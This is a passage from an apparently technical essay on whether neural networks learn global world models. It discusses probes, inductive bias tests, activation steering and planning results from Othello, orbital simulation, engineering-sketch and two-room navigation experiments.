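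A second Othello model, trained on championship games, scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When 1% of moves were replaced at random, it completed 66% of games legally. The board probe and the next-move test had shown little difference between the two models. Strong players avoid many legal moves, which may explain some of the low distinction recall, but it doesn't explain why the model made illegal moves after a replacement. Random games cover far more positions, so a model trained on them cannot rely on familiar openings.

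Passing such a test shows that a model keeps track of the complete state, but not how it arranges that state. A collection of local rules that correctly updated all 64 squares would pass, even if the model had no layout in which neighbouring squares had similar directions. Conversely, a model could arrange the intersections of Manhattan like a map and still fail to track its position after a detour.

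### What a model learns from a few new examples

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained model generalizes after fine-tuning on many small, artificial datasets. In the simplest version, the researchers give every state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few sequences, and test it on others. If the model generalizes by state, it should make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same state, whatever the labels, and often different predictions for sequences that lead to different states.

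Their main example was a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on planets in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data, and its predictions were poor.

They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 systems to predict the strength of the force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

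This comparison across solar systems is less fair than it seems, because a planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its orbit. The sun accelerates a planet at distance r by GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass, so the planet's own mass has no effect on this acceleration. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so a planet's mass could show up only in a slight movement of the sun. The model received positions in steps of about 0.014 astronomical units, almost three times the distance by which Jupiter displaces our sun. It therefore had little chance of learning a planet's mass in a new system, while its competitor was given the mass. The formula search may have returned strange formulas because an essential variable was missing.

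The result for our own solar system is harder to dismiss, because the model already had the positions and fine-tuning on some of the true forces could supply each planet's mass, yet the model still failed to produce the right forces. But predicting an orbit doesn't require a concept of force, since Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model lacks a readily available representation of force, but not that it lacks a consistent account of orbits.

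Pretraining also gave little advantage on new Othello tasks. The transformer scored 0.703 with pretraining and 0.708 without it on treating sequences with the same board alike, where 1 is perfect. Pretraining lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.843 to 0.624, and lowered that score for four other architectures too. The pretrained models tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong position that had exactly the right set of legal moves.

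These results don't contradict the earlier Othello model's near-perfect scores, because both the models and the tests were different. The compression test measures what a model does on the task it was trained for, while the inductive bias probe measures which of its information is easiest to use for something new. A model may represent the whole board but make the legal moves more prominent because it needs them for its output. A linear probe for the board would then succeed, but fine-tuning on a few examples could still produce a rule based on legal moves. The inductive bias probe does have some practical value, since models that scored better on it also learned new tasks about the board better, such as identifying which player has more discs.

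### Decodable, but not in the answer

A model sometimes fails to express information that a probe can decode from it. Liang and colleagues asked their eight language models directly about the relation between two elements of an engineering sketch, using the same eight options as the linear probe. The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 in macro-F1, while the models' answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B chose "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such biases toward particular options raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still far below the probes' scores.

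Liang and colleagues then tried two kinds of intervention on three of the models. In activation patching, they added noise to the tokens of one element and then restored its original activation at one layer. Restoring it at layer 4 recovered the probe's original prediction in 75 to 84% of the cases where the noise had changed it. This shows that information about the element reaches the activations that the probe reads, but it gives little evidence about whether the model uses that information to answer.

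The steering experiment did test the model's answers. The researchers took the average activation for "parallel", subtracted the average for "no constraint", and added the result to the activations of unconstrained pairs. Even at the greatest steering strength, no more than 7% of answers changed to "parallel", about the same as when they added random directions.

The models may have a usable direction for "parallel" even though steering failed. They answered so badly that their representation of the relation may not have affected their answers, in which case no edit to it would have helped. After fine-tuning on only 400 examples with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, the same three models scored between 0.637 and 0.699. Fine-tuning may have made the representation affect the answers, but Liang and colleagues point out that it may also have changed the representation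 itself.

### A good map and a poor plan

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar gap in a system that plans its own movements. LeWorldModel turns each video frame into a vector and predicts how an action will change that vector. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the vector for the goal. In the simplest test, a dot moves around two rooms connected by a door.

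Singh rebuilt the system and decoded the dot's position linearly with an R² of 0.998. The R² was still 0.997 after Singh corrected four steps in how the system processed images and actions. The table shows how often different versions reached goals 25 or 100 frames away in a recorded episode. Prediction error is measured relative to the error from predicting that nothing moves.

| Model | Prediction error, one step | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
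|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, before corrections | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original authors' | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's, after corrections | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The corrected model was the best at reaching near goals, beating the original paper's result of about 87%. It did much worse with far goals, and with 50 steps it ended up slightly farther from them on average than random actions did. Position was easy to decode, so a lack of position information was probably not the problem. Singh suggests that the accurate models overshoot because their predictions lead the planner to choose extreme actions, but did not test this.

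Each version was trained only once, and the two models that overshot also received three frames of context instead of one, which weakens the comparison. The result shows that accurate position information is not enough for a system to plan well over long distances. The encoder may lack a map, but the fault could instead lie in the prediction step or the planner.

Singh also describes a simpler failure, in which the planning tests for three training runs used a simplified drawing of the rooms that looked almost the same to a person. The model did worse than random actions in these tests, while the position probe still scored 0.99 on frames from the real environment. Because the probe was tested only on those frames, its score did not reflect the representation's failure on slightly different images.

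### How erasing and steering can mislead

An intervention on a probed direction can fail even when the network uses the property. In the earlier example, two unrelated properties, a and b, give the activation (a + b, b), and a perfect probe for a has the weights (1, −1).

Adding the vector (1, −1) to the activation raises a by 2 but also lowers b by 1. Raising a alone requires adding (1, 0). Editing a property along the direction that best reads it can therefore change other properties too, which may be why Baldwin's edit to A1 spread to B2. Editing with the difference between average activations, as Liang and colleagues did, avoids this only if b has the same average in both groups.

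Erasing a direction can cause the same confusion. Removing the component along (1, −1) leaves (a/2 + b, a/2 + b), so both coordinates now mix a and b. A network that used only b, and read it from the second coordinate, would perform worse. An experimenter who saw this might conclude that the network used a.

The opposite error can occur when a network stores a property twice. Suppose the activation is (a, a + n), where n is a little noise. A probe would use the first coordinate, but if an experimenter erased that coordinate, the network could still get a from the second. Its unchanged performance would look like evidence that it doesn't use a. Training a new probe after the erasure would reveal the second copy.

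### What would show that a network uses a global variable?

Even a clean edit with the right effect can leave the choice between a map and country labels open. Return to the network with one coordinate per country and three countries whose average latitudes are 10, 40 and 60 degrees north. Take a city in the first country, with activation (1, 0, 0), and shift it along the latitude probe's weights until the probe reads 40 degrees. The new activation is about

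(0.37, 0.08, 0.55)

The probe now gives exactly the same reading as for the second country, but that country's feature is almost inactive. The activation is mostly a mixture of the countries at 10 and 60 degrees. The edit would seem to work if the experimenter checked only whether the model's answers moved north, but the experimenter would have no reason to expect the model to treat the city as a place at 40 degrees.

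An edit therefore has to have the same effect in every region. An edit that means "10 degrees farther north" should make the model treat a city in Kenya, Spain or Norway as if it were that much farther north. The model's comparisons between the city and other places, including places on other continents, should change accordingly, while its answers about language or population stay the same. Researchers should learn the edit from some countries and test it on others, because otherwise it could contain a separate adjustment for each country. Baldwin's change of turn in Othello comes closest to this kind of test, because one edit had a known correct effect on every disc. The experiments described earlier that edited place representations did not test whether one shift has the same effect across regions.

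The matching edit can be a different vector in different places. On a circle of months, the step from January to February points in a different direction from the step from July to August, and directions also vary this way on a curved map. But the rule that produces the edit, such as "rotate by one twelfth of a circle", must stay the same. The researcher must fix that rule before testing it on new regions, because a rule flexible enough to fit each region separately could again supply the global structure itself.
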